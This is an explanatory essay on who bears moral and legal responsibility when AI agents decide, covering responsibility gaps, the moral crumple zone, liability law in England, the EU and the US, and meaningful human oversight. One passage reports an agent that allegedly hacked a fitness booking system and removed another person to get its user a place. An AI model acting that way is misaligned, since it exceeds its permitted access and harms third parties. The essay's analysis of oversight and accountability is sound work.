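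Blaming an organization has drawbacks, since a hospital has no conscience and a fine may come out of the budget for treating future patients. But a hospital can apologize, change its rules and dismiss people, and it will still exist after its managers have left.

### Whether the gap is overstated

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no such gap exists. He says that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding better conduct, and that these remain available when no culprit can be found. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think responsibility has several parts, but conclude that each can fail separately. The humanities grants case supports them. It was easy to see who had cancelled the grants, but the grantees needed a court order to get most of the documents that explained how.

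In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who believe in such gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. One worry is that people will become careless if nobody can blame them, but penalties that don't depend on blame can keep them careful. Another is that victims are owed a culprit. Ruth's family may well want one, but if nobody did wrong, they are instead owed an honest search for one and an explanation.

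Responsibility gaps might sometimes be welcome. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports Danaher's argument that they can relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. A consultant who must choose between two patients with equal claims to a bed may be troubled by the decision for years, and an agent could spare her that by making it for her. But the argument does not excuse overlooking a note, which is not a tragic choice, or excuse whoever decided how many beds the hospital should have.

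In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) blame part of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers apply it to a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant apply it to a being that can give itself moral law. When a company explains a failure as "autonomous behavior", it draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions. In Undark (2026), a bioethicist who works in neurointensive care similarly warns against "responsibility laundering" through agents. Both warnings are useful, but neither refutes Matthias, whose argument does not depend on treating the machine as a moral agent. He doubts that the people behind it knew enough to deserve blame, so answering him requires evidence of what they knew.

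### The moral crumple zone

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may still blame somebody. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame. This protects the system and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Ruth's nurse is in that position, because the log shows that she received the message at 2:41 and that Ruth did not get the bed.

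In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in their jobs. The six doctors could evaluate and override the AI's suggestions, and they made the final decision. The five finance workers had much less power. Software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain the result to customers. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one said. Another described two very similar applicants, one approved and the other denied, and could only tell the one who was denied that he was sorry.

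Two bank managers described bankruptcies caused by natural disasters or medical insurance problems. They thought the system had missed important context in these cases, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains accountable for a decision after the authority to make it has shifted to the AI.

The five workers in the management group faced a subtler pressure to follow the AI. A recruiting director could reject its recommendation, but then "you have to explain yourself to the team", whereas following it required no explanation. If a hospital worked this way, a nurse with a cancel button might hesitate to use it, because she would have to defend her choice and colleagues who deferred to the agent would not have to.

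The interviews are good evidence that workers have to explain decisions they did not make. They are weaker evidence for the crumple zone, because a worker can face an angry customer without taking the blame in an inquiry. The sample was small, each of the three arrangements came mostly from one industry, and the systems included scheduling software, underwriting software and other decision aids, so the findings may not apply to language-model agents. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the people who had chosen the systems.

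Advice to companies can make the problem worse. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, based on a panel of 29 experts. The article recommends naming a human accountable for every decision, but also keeping responsibility shared among those who build an agent, deploy it and define its use. The two recommendations are compatible only if the named person has real power. A hospital would help close the gap in active responsibility by naming the director who can switch the agent off, rather than the night nurse, who could only take the blame.

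Developers can also shift responsibility to users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined make users responsible for an agent's output, however much the agent did on its own. In an example about web browsing, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) instead uses a record of the agent's steps to assign responsibility. The developer bears some of it for releasing the agent without checking how those steps work together, and the user's share is negligible unless she had authorized the action or knew of the risk. This seems much fairer, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of failure should count.

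The problem grows when several models handle one decision. SmarterArticles describes a framework from the journal *Digital Society* in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agent's workflow, a "responsibility cascade". Suppose five models from five suppliers handle the bed decision in turn, and each makes an independent error on 1% of nights. Every supplier can truthfully say that its model is 99% reliable, but at least one model will err on 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of nights. The hospital, not the suppliers, chose that combined error rate when it connected the five models, and it could have measured the rate before using them. In this example, the hospital therefore bears most of the responsibility, because it put the system together.

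### The developer, the hospital and the nurse

Matthias's two conditions for blame give different results for each party in Ruth's case.

| | Developer | Hospital | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the decision | Some: it shaped how the model reads notes, but did not choose this use | Yes: it chose the task and left out an approval step | No: she could not cancel the decision |
| Could foresee this kind of error | Yes, and gave a warning | Yes, from the warning and its own test | Only if the hospital had told her |
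| Could foresee this error on this night | No | No | No, though she recognized it afterwards |
| Does the argument excuse them? | Mostly | No | Yes |

The developer's excuse depends on its warning and on having had no part in choosing this use. If the developer had advertised the agent for allocating beds, or had withheld an easy fix, it would share the blame with the hospital.

For the hospital, the argument fails on both control and foresight. The hospital knew that the agent would make errors of this kind and that nobody on the ward could stop them, so it did not need to know that the agent would misread Ruth's record that night. Its best remaining defense is that the agent made fewer errors than the consultants, but that defense fails if the phone calls would have been safer than the agent.

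The nurse has a complete excuse. A cancel button would change that only if she had the time and knowledge to use it.

Ruth's death might have been nobody's fault if the developer and the hospital had both tested the agent thoroughly and found no problem with old notes, the consultant had been required to confirm each choice, and the agent's summary had hidden the newer note so well that any careful doctor would have approved. That would be a real gap in responsibility, because ignoring her wishes would have been wrong if a doctor had done it knowingly. But the hospital would know about the problem once it had investigated. If it left the agent unchanged and another patient died in the same way, it could no longer say that nobody could have foreseen the death.

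## Who is liable in law for what an agent decides

Ruth's family can claim compensation without first settling whether anyone deserves blame for her death. They cannot claim it from the agent, because AI has no legal personality. Responsibility has to fall on other parties, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. An agent also owns nothing, so it could not pay compensation even if a court ordered it to.

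Claims for compensation usually take one of four routes.

| Route | Whom the claimant can sue | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A binding promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed her a duty of care | The duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that the failure caused |
| Vicarious liability | The employer of the person at fault | A legal wrong that an employee committed in the course of their work |
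| Product liability | The product's maker, and sometimes its importer or seller | A defect, and harm of a recognized kind that the defect caused |

The claimant does not always have to show carelessness. A supplier that promises delivery by Friday and delivers on Monday has broken its contract however hard it tried. In product liability, a court looks mainly at the product's safety, so a careful maker can still lose.

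Under English law, a hospital probably isn't liable for an agent's mistakes in the way it is for a nurse's, because that liability requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that a panel of legal experts took this view in a draft statement, but added that employers are liable for employees who use AI negligently. Ruth's family could therefore claim against the hospital for the carelessness of the manager who set up the agent without checking that the ward could stop it.

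### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, as a broker does when buying shares for a client. Contracts that agents make within their authority bind the principal. Deborah DeMott, a leading American scholar of agency law, argues that AI agents do not qualify. Her reasons, as Mik (2026) summarizes them in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, are that legal agency requires two persons who both consent to it and that the agent must be able to pay for losses it causes. DeMott therefore regards an AI agent as a tool.

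She would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. Under this doctrine, a company that leads outsiders to believe someone may act for it cannot later deny that authority. A supplier could then rely on a deal with the hospital's purchasing agent without knowing the agent's private instructions. Mik doubts that this is necessary, since the user of a tool is already legally responsible for what it does. She also doubts that the doctrine always fits, because a shopper on Amazon's website probably sees one company and not a principal with a separate agent.

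For ordinary purchases, the contract would usually bind the hospital on either view. The choice between them matters more for deciding what the hospital knew. The law generally treats principals as knowing what their agents know, so if an AI agent were a legal agent, its deployer might be treated as knowing everything in the model. Mik objects that the doctrine was made for human memory, and that nobody can easily extract knowledge from a neural network. Ruth's family would not need the doctrine to show what the hospital knew, since her newer note was in its own records.

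An early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reached a similar result with little legal theory. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

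The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot had only given information, so the case does not settle who is liable when an agent acts. But in June 2026 a German court took a similar approach to a much larger company. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves. That defense would be even weaker for a patient who asks a chatbot because she cannot judge her own symptoms.

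### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, published the final version of its statement on liability for AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", a definition that the law firm A&O Shearman calls deceptively simple and all-encompassing.

The definition does not mention learning or language models, so a purchasing program that follows fixed rules could qualify if it acts on its own. Acting without human approval is also what makes these cases hard. If the hospital's buyer does not approve each order, a claimant has no buyer's decision to examine and has to look for an earlier mistake by somebody who built the agent or set it up.

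Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's conclusion that English law can already resolve most disputes over AI without special legislation. This is convincing for Ruth's family. Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care, and English law treats some such duties as non-delegable, so a hospital remains responsible for them even if it gives the task to somebody else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement has more on how these duties apply to AI. If the duty covers the allocation of beds, the hospital should still be responsible when it gives that task to software.

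The final statement also has more on harms with several causes. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In some cases, English courts instead accept proof that the carelessness materially contributed to the harm. This could help Ruth's family if the hospital argued that the agent's error and the consultant's slow reply each contributed to an unknown extent. A claimant's own carelessness, known as contributory negligence, reduces the damages.

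The Taskforce concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. These conclusions are compatible if the model and the finished agent come from different companies. A company that sells a bed-allocation agent knows what its customers will use it for, while the company that trained the underlying model may not know the product exists.

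English courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. Each published test of a model therefore makes it harder for its developer to claim that a harm was unforeseeable, as the triage study did for OpenAI in the case of asthma.

A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's finding that software updates could help to show that an application's developer has taken on a duty of care. Developers could also be liable where they have created a "source of danger". The finding on updates matters for chatbots that change continuously, because a company that keeps improving a product also keeps some control over it.

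A&O Shearman also reports the Taskforce's finding that professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. In the bed example, the agent made 6 serious errors on nights when consultants made 10. A hospital that kept the consultants could one day have to explain the extra errors, but for now it would probably have a good defense. English courts usually accept a doctor's conduct if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their reasons withstand logical scrutiny. One test on 200 nights would be unlikely to make every responsible doctor switch. Even if a hospital had to use the agent, it could keep its override by having a consultant confirm each choice.

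The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but it may still influence judges, who have adopted some of the Taskforce's earlier statements, including the one on cryptoassets. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the statement does not cover how contracts are formed or how public authorities use AI. It therefore offers little help to a hospital that wants to escape a bad deal, or to someone whose grant a government cancelled.

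### California's ban on one defense

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) is aimed at the excuse that Air Canada tried. Since 1 January 2026, anyone in the state who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a claim by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the provision. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed a federation of labor unions among the bill's supporters and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

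AB 316 does not make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove her case on one of the usual legal grounds, and the defendant keeps every other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The defendant may also present evidence that someone else was at fault. The California Legislature clarified these limits by amending the bill in September 2025.

Matthias gives two grounds for excusing people, lack of control and lack of foresight, and AB 316 removes only the first. A developer can no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the action. In many cases, the same engineers could support either argument with much the same evidence.

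The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. It may change few results, because the argument it bars was already weak. The tribunal in *Moffatt* and McMahon in the humanities grants case both rejected versions of that argument without such a law. The ban may mainly save claimants the cost of answering the argument.

The ban also does little to settle which of several companies is responsible. Srinivasan (2026) notes that the ban assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. If five suppliers' models handle a bed decision in turn, each supplier can still blame the other four. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, proposes joint and several liability in a model bill for American states. A claimant could then collect the full sum from any liable company, and the companies would have to divide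 the cost among themselves.

### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds a commercial product around a defective model, an injured person may be able to claim from the model's developer as well as the company.

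A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after release. A maker usually escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates that the maker still controlled. A maker can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defense.

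The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

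These rules address a problem Winters could face in the United States, where the company holds most of the evidence about an old version of its chatbot. A European claimant would still benefit from a duty to preserve that version, because a court cannot order a company to disclose something it no longer has.

Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses. A person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. She can also claim for damaged property unless she used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data if she never used it for work. She cannot claim for a purely financial loss, such as the extra money she paid under a bad contract.

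A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. It included a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose money or suffer discrimination because of an AI system therefore still depend mainly on national law.

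### When a bad decision is a legal wrong

Expected utility appears in the law of negligence, though in a different role from the one it has in decision theory. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. If the precaution only reduces the risk, a court should compare B with the reduction in expected harm.

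Suppose a health chatbot has 5,000 conversations a year about worsening asthma, and a nurse could review each one for $40. The burden of reviewing them all would be $200,000 a year. Suppose that, without the reviews, bad advice causes one serious injury a year, with a loss of $2 million, and that the nurses would prevent four in five of these injuries. The reviews would prevent an average of $1.6 million in losses a year, which is more than the burden, so a company that omits them is careless.

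Hand's test resembles the triage threshold, but it applies to the company's choice of precautions, while the threshold applies to the advice given to one patient. A company can take every reasonable precaution and still have its chatbot give one patient terrible advice. Hand's test also counts losses to everyone, including people the agent was never meant to serve. English judges and many American courts weigh similar considerations without a formula.

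Inconsistency, the first sense of an expected utility violation, is not normally a legal wrong. A private buyer may choose suppliers on a whim. If the hospital's agent picks whichever supplier comes first on the list, the one in second place usually has no claim. The position changes where a law requires equal treatment. PYMNTS reports that an American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers. (Governments also face constitutional limits, as in the humanities grants case.)

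A model's inconsistency is more useful as evidence that its deployer was careless. If the order of the options led to an injury, and the deployer had skipped the inexpensive check of swapping them, Hand's test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, would strongly support a finding of negligence.

A principal's loss is not enough by itself to establish liability, because the law lets people make bad bargains. The principal has to show that someone owed her a duty and breached it. Even a professional negotiator usually promises only reasonable care and skill, not the best possible price. In Liang and Xu's game, a patient buyer's agents won 71% of the surplus when the benchmark was about 91%. A court would compare the 71% with what a competent buyer would have achieved, and few human buyers would reach the benchmark.

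Most of the losses in Project Deal would therefore not be legal wrongs, even though they were real. The losing contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment are a better basis for a claim, because the agents had been told to refuse such contracts and a simple calculation would have identified them.

### Model developers and the American proposals

The rules above make it fairly hard to hold a model's developer liable. The developer often has no contract with the person its model harms, it can say it did not foresee a particular use, and in many places it can dispute that its model is a product. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also considers current law inadequate and proposes three changes.

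These gaps matter more in the United States because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go beyond their instructions. If claimants cannot win such cases because the law does not cover these agents, a policy that relies on lawsuits will not work well.

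According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a central dispute is whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The first rule, strict liability, requires no proof of fault. The second is negligence. In the asthma example, a company that pays $200,000 for the nurses has met Hand's test. Injuries worth $400,000 a year will still occur, and the patients bear that cost under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability.

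Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for safer designs that a court would never think to require. Patients also don't have to prove what precautions were available. But a company that must pay for every injury, and earns little from the people its chatbot helps, might withdraw a service that does more good than harm. Lawfare similarly suggests that encouraging developers to release imperfect agents may be desirable, and argues that users should bear more responsibility when they can understand the risks. That seems fair to a hospital with its own test results, but much less fair to a patient.

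Several American proposals would shift more responsibility to developers. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in a product's design (text on congress.wiki). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover ordinary bad deals or a single missed emergency.

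The broadest clause is in the draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the clause would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and calls this regime ambitious. The bill has support from both parties but only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states could add to, so California could probably keep its ban.

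The clause seems to fit a case described by Axios, in which an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. That person was a third party who had never chosen to use the agent, and Ruth was in much the same position. But a hospital that overpays through its own agent is not a third party in the ordinary sense, and neither is a patient who asks a chatbot for advice. The clause would not help either of them unless the final text defines "third party" broadly.

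### A bad deal

Suppose the hospital subscribes to a purchasing agent from the agent's developer. The agent buys 500 packs of a drug at $900 each, although another supplier was offering the same packs at $600 on the same terms, so the hospital loses $150,000.

The hospital could first try to undo the purchase. The deal is probably binding, because the hospital set up the agent to make contracts and the supplier did nothing wrong by getting a good price. There are exceptions if the supplier lied or knew that the hospital was mistaken about the terms. Merely paying too much is not a mistake of that kind.

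It is hard to establish what each party knew when software acts for both sides. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a currency exchange in Singapore reversed trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the trades stood. Because the winning side's program followed fixed rules, most of the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote it. This method would work badly for a language model, which composes its offers during the negotiation. A court might instead look at what the company using the model told it to do, or whether anyone there noticed a mistaken price in time to correct it.

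The hospital could also sue the developer for breach of contract, and its claim would be much stronger if the developer had promised that the agent would compare prices before buying. Many terms of service, though, make the user responsible for the agent's output. English courts can strike out an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, but they are less likely to do so for a hospital that could have bargained for better terms than for a consumer.

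The hospital's other legal options are weaker. Courts seldom award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. Vicarious liability would not help, because the hospital would be answering for its own manager's mistake. The European directive does not let companies claim, and it excludes purely financial losses. California's ban would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the hospital would still have to show that the developer had broken a duty.

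The hospital will therefore probably bear the loss. That seems acceptable when it chose to leave out an approval step, and it gives the hospital a reason to restore one. The same outcome is harder to accept for a private customer whose agent overpays by a few dollars at a time, since a lawsuit would cost far more than she could recover. There is also some doubt about what she has agreed to, because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes, it is unsettled whether a consumer has notice of a company's terms when her agent accepts them.

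### A missed emergency

Suppose a woman with asthma tells a health chatbot that she has been wheezing for twelve hours and that four doses from her inhaler have barely helped. The chatbot advises her to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. She stays at home, stops breathing during the night and suffers brain damage. The chatbot's developer also runs the service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health.

A patient's contract claim depends on the terms of service, which probably include a warning that the chatbot does not replace a doctor. The warning may affect how much care she could expect. In England, however, a company cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence caused.

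In negligence, she must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. A court would have good reason to find that it did, because the developer offered to help people decide how urgently they needed a doctor. To prove that the developer failed in that duty, she could cite the published test and the low cost of having a nurse review such cases. In response, the developer could cite the doctor who considered it acceptable for a patient in this condition to wait.

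She also has to prove that better care would have made a difference. Arguing that the developer should have used a competitor's model would not be enough, because a competitor's model would probably have given her the same advice. In the rerun of the triage test, other models missed the symptom-only asthma case 8 times in 12. They never missed the version with test results in that format, so the argument would be much stronger for a patient who had supplied them. Without test results, she would do better to argue that a nurse should have seen her message.

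Next she must show that she would have gone to the hospital and that treatment would probably have saved her from brain damage. If prompt treatment had a 70% chance of success, an English court would treat success as proved and award full compensation, but at 45% she would normally get nothing. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, and he lost his claim. Under expected utility theory, those 17 percentage points are a serious loss, but this part of the law does not compensate for them.

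Vicarious liability would help the patient only if she could identify a careless employee, such as a manager who had seen the asthma results and decided to do nothing. Her claim would be simpler if a hospital nurse had read the chatbot's answer and sent her home, because the hospital would be liable for the nurse's negligence.

In the European Union, a person injured because of a model's decision would not have to prove carelessness under the new Product Liability Directive. The Directive covers personal injury, and she could ask a court to presume a defect if the technology made one too difficult to prove. But she would need to show that the problem lay in a product, and according to the Directive's preamble, information is not a product. The EU's highest court took the same view of printed advice in 2021, under the old product rules. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated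 horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and the court ruled that a reader who injured her foot could not claim against the newspaper under those rules.

The developer would compare its chatbot's answer to that newspaper column. She could reply that the column was the same for every reader, whereas the chatbot produced a recommendation from her symptoms, much as a faulty medical device produces a wrong reading. Her argument seems better, because the fault lay in how the software processed what she told it. If a court disagreed, she would have to prove negligence instead.

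## Keeping a person able to override the decision

Compensation cannot undo brain damage, so a patient would much rather have somebody able to stop a bad decision in time. Campaigners and governments have debated this most thoroughly over autonomous weapons, where they settled on the principle of "meaningful human control". It holds that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

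### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their definition of meaningful human control on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, the action must come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces is not fully responsible for failing to help somebody in the street if he sees every reason to help but is unable to go out. A brainwashed woman is not fully responsible either, because the reasons she responds to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same two tests to people who act through a machine, and call them tracking and tracing.

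Tracking means that the system's behavior changes when the relevant human reasons or facts change. An image classifier failed at this when it learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its photographs, but it would have called any husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, the agent in the intensive-care example would have passed over Ruth whether or not she had changed her mind, because it was tracking an old note rather than her wishes.

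Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts that duty but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. A hospital could end up in this position if the developer's warning about outdated notes reached the purchasing department but not the manager in charge of beds.

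Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons say that a human operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that a commander who has planned the mission properly is already in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the second view in principle, but doubt that today's commanders understand these weapons well enough. They also point out that people can gain control by changing a machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, a hospital could let its agent allocate beds only among patients whose wishes a doctor had confirmed that day.

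Meaningful human control does not guarantee good decisions either. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has plenty of control, and is guilty for that reason. The concept is therefore most useful for making sure that somebody can answer for what a system does. Ruth also needed somebody who could override one particular decision at 2:41 in the morning.

### What a working override needs

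A person can override a decision only if she has the information to see that it is wrong, enough time, the competence to judge it, and the authority to change it, and if the resulting action can still be reversed. The table applies these five requirements to people from earlier examples.

| | Hospital buyer with an hour to cancel | Ruth's nurse | Patient using a health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
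| Information | Partly: sees the order, but not what a better agent would have paid | Yes: knows the note is out of date | Partly: knows her symptoms, but not what they mean |
| Time | One hour | At most 24 minutes | Usually enough |
| Competence | Yes, for most orders | Yes | No |
| Authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reversible action | Yes, until the hour is up | Not once Daniel is in the bed | Yes, until the illness gets worse |

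An override fails if any one of its five requirements is missing. If each is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are met only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so improving just one often achieves little. A cancel button would have given Ruth's nurse the authority she lacked, but she would have had only the few minutes before the porters arrived to use it.

People can also lose skill at a task once a machine does it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma (a potentially precancerous growth) in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a hospital that expects its consultants to step in when an agent fails should probably have them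 make some decisions unaided.

Even someone who meets all five requirements has to want to intervene. The officials who cancelled the humanities grants could have rejected any of ChatGPT's answers but apparently never did.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

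Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could try to escape it by having an employee click "approve" on everything. European data protection regulators have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed a related loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicted whether people would repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and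 the agency would have denied making a decision.

The judgment matters for language-model agents because many of them will formally only make recommendations. If a hospital's staff nearly always follow an agent's ranking of patients, their signature may not exempt that ranking from Article 22. The court did not say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so it would not help a hospital whose AI purchasing agent overpays.

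Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

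The list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. It does not include ordinary purchasing, so Article 14 would not have required the hospital to keep its buyer's one-hour window. An amendment has also delayed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

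Article 14 covers information, competence and authority well, but it covers time and reversibility much less. In triage, for example, stopping the system does not help a patient who needed the bed an hour earlier.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to identify the points at which a person must approve an action, particularly if the action is high-stakes or irreversible. It also warns that people can start approving actions out of habit, and advises organizations to check whether their human oversight still works. This guidance fits a hospital's purchasing agent better than the EU's rules do, but it is voluntary. A claimant might still cite it as evidence of what counted as reasonable care in 2026.

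### Whether reviewers catch errors

Ben Green challenged the assumption behind these rules, that a person who can catch a mistake usually will. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies blame the staff who were supposed to supervise them. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

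Green was writing mainly about software that produced risk scores. A language model also gives its reasons in fluent prose, which might help a reviewer spot a mistake or persuade her to accept it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and they could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice about 93% of the time when it was right and about 80% of the time when it was wrong.

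Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 50 of them are mistakes. A reviewer with those rates would stop 10 of the 50 mistakes and block about 67 of the 950 good actions. Leaving aside her time, reviewing is worthwhile only if letting one mistake through does more than about seven times as much harm as blocking one good action. A missed medical emergency easily meets that condition, but a mistaken lamp purchase does not.

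The puzzles were designed to mislead people, and little depended on the answers, so a professional reviewer might do better. Shaw and Nave also found that small payments for correct answers, together with immediate feedback, raised the share of wrong advice that people overruled by 19 percentage points, while a thirty-second time limit lowered it by 12. An employer controls both of these conditions. A reviewer who has to finish two hundred approvals in a morning works under time pressure and gets no immediate feedback.

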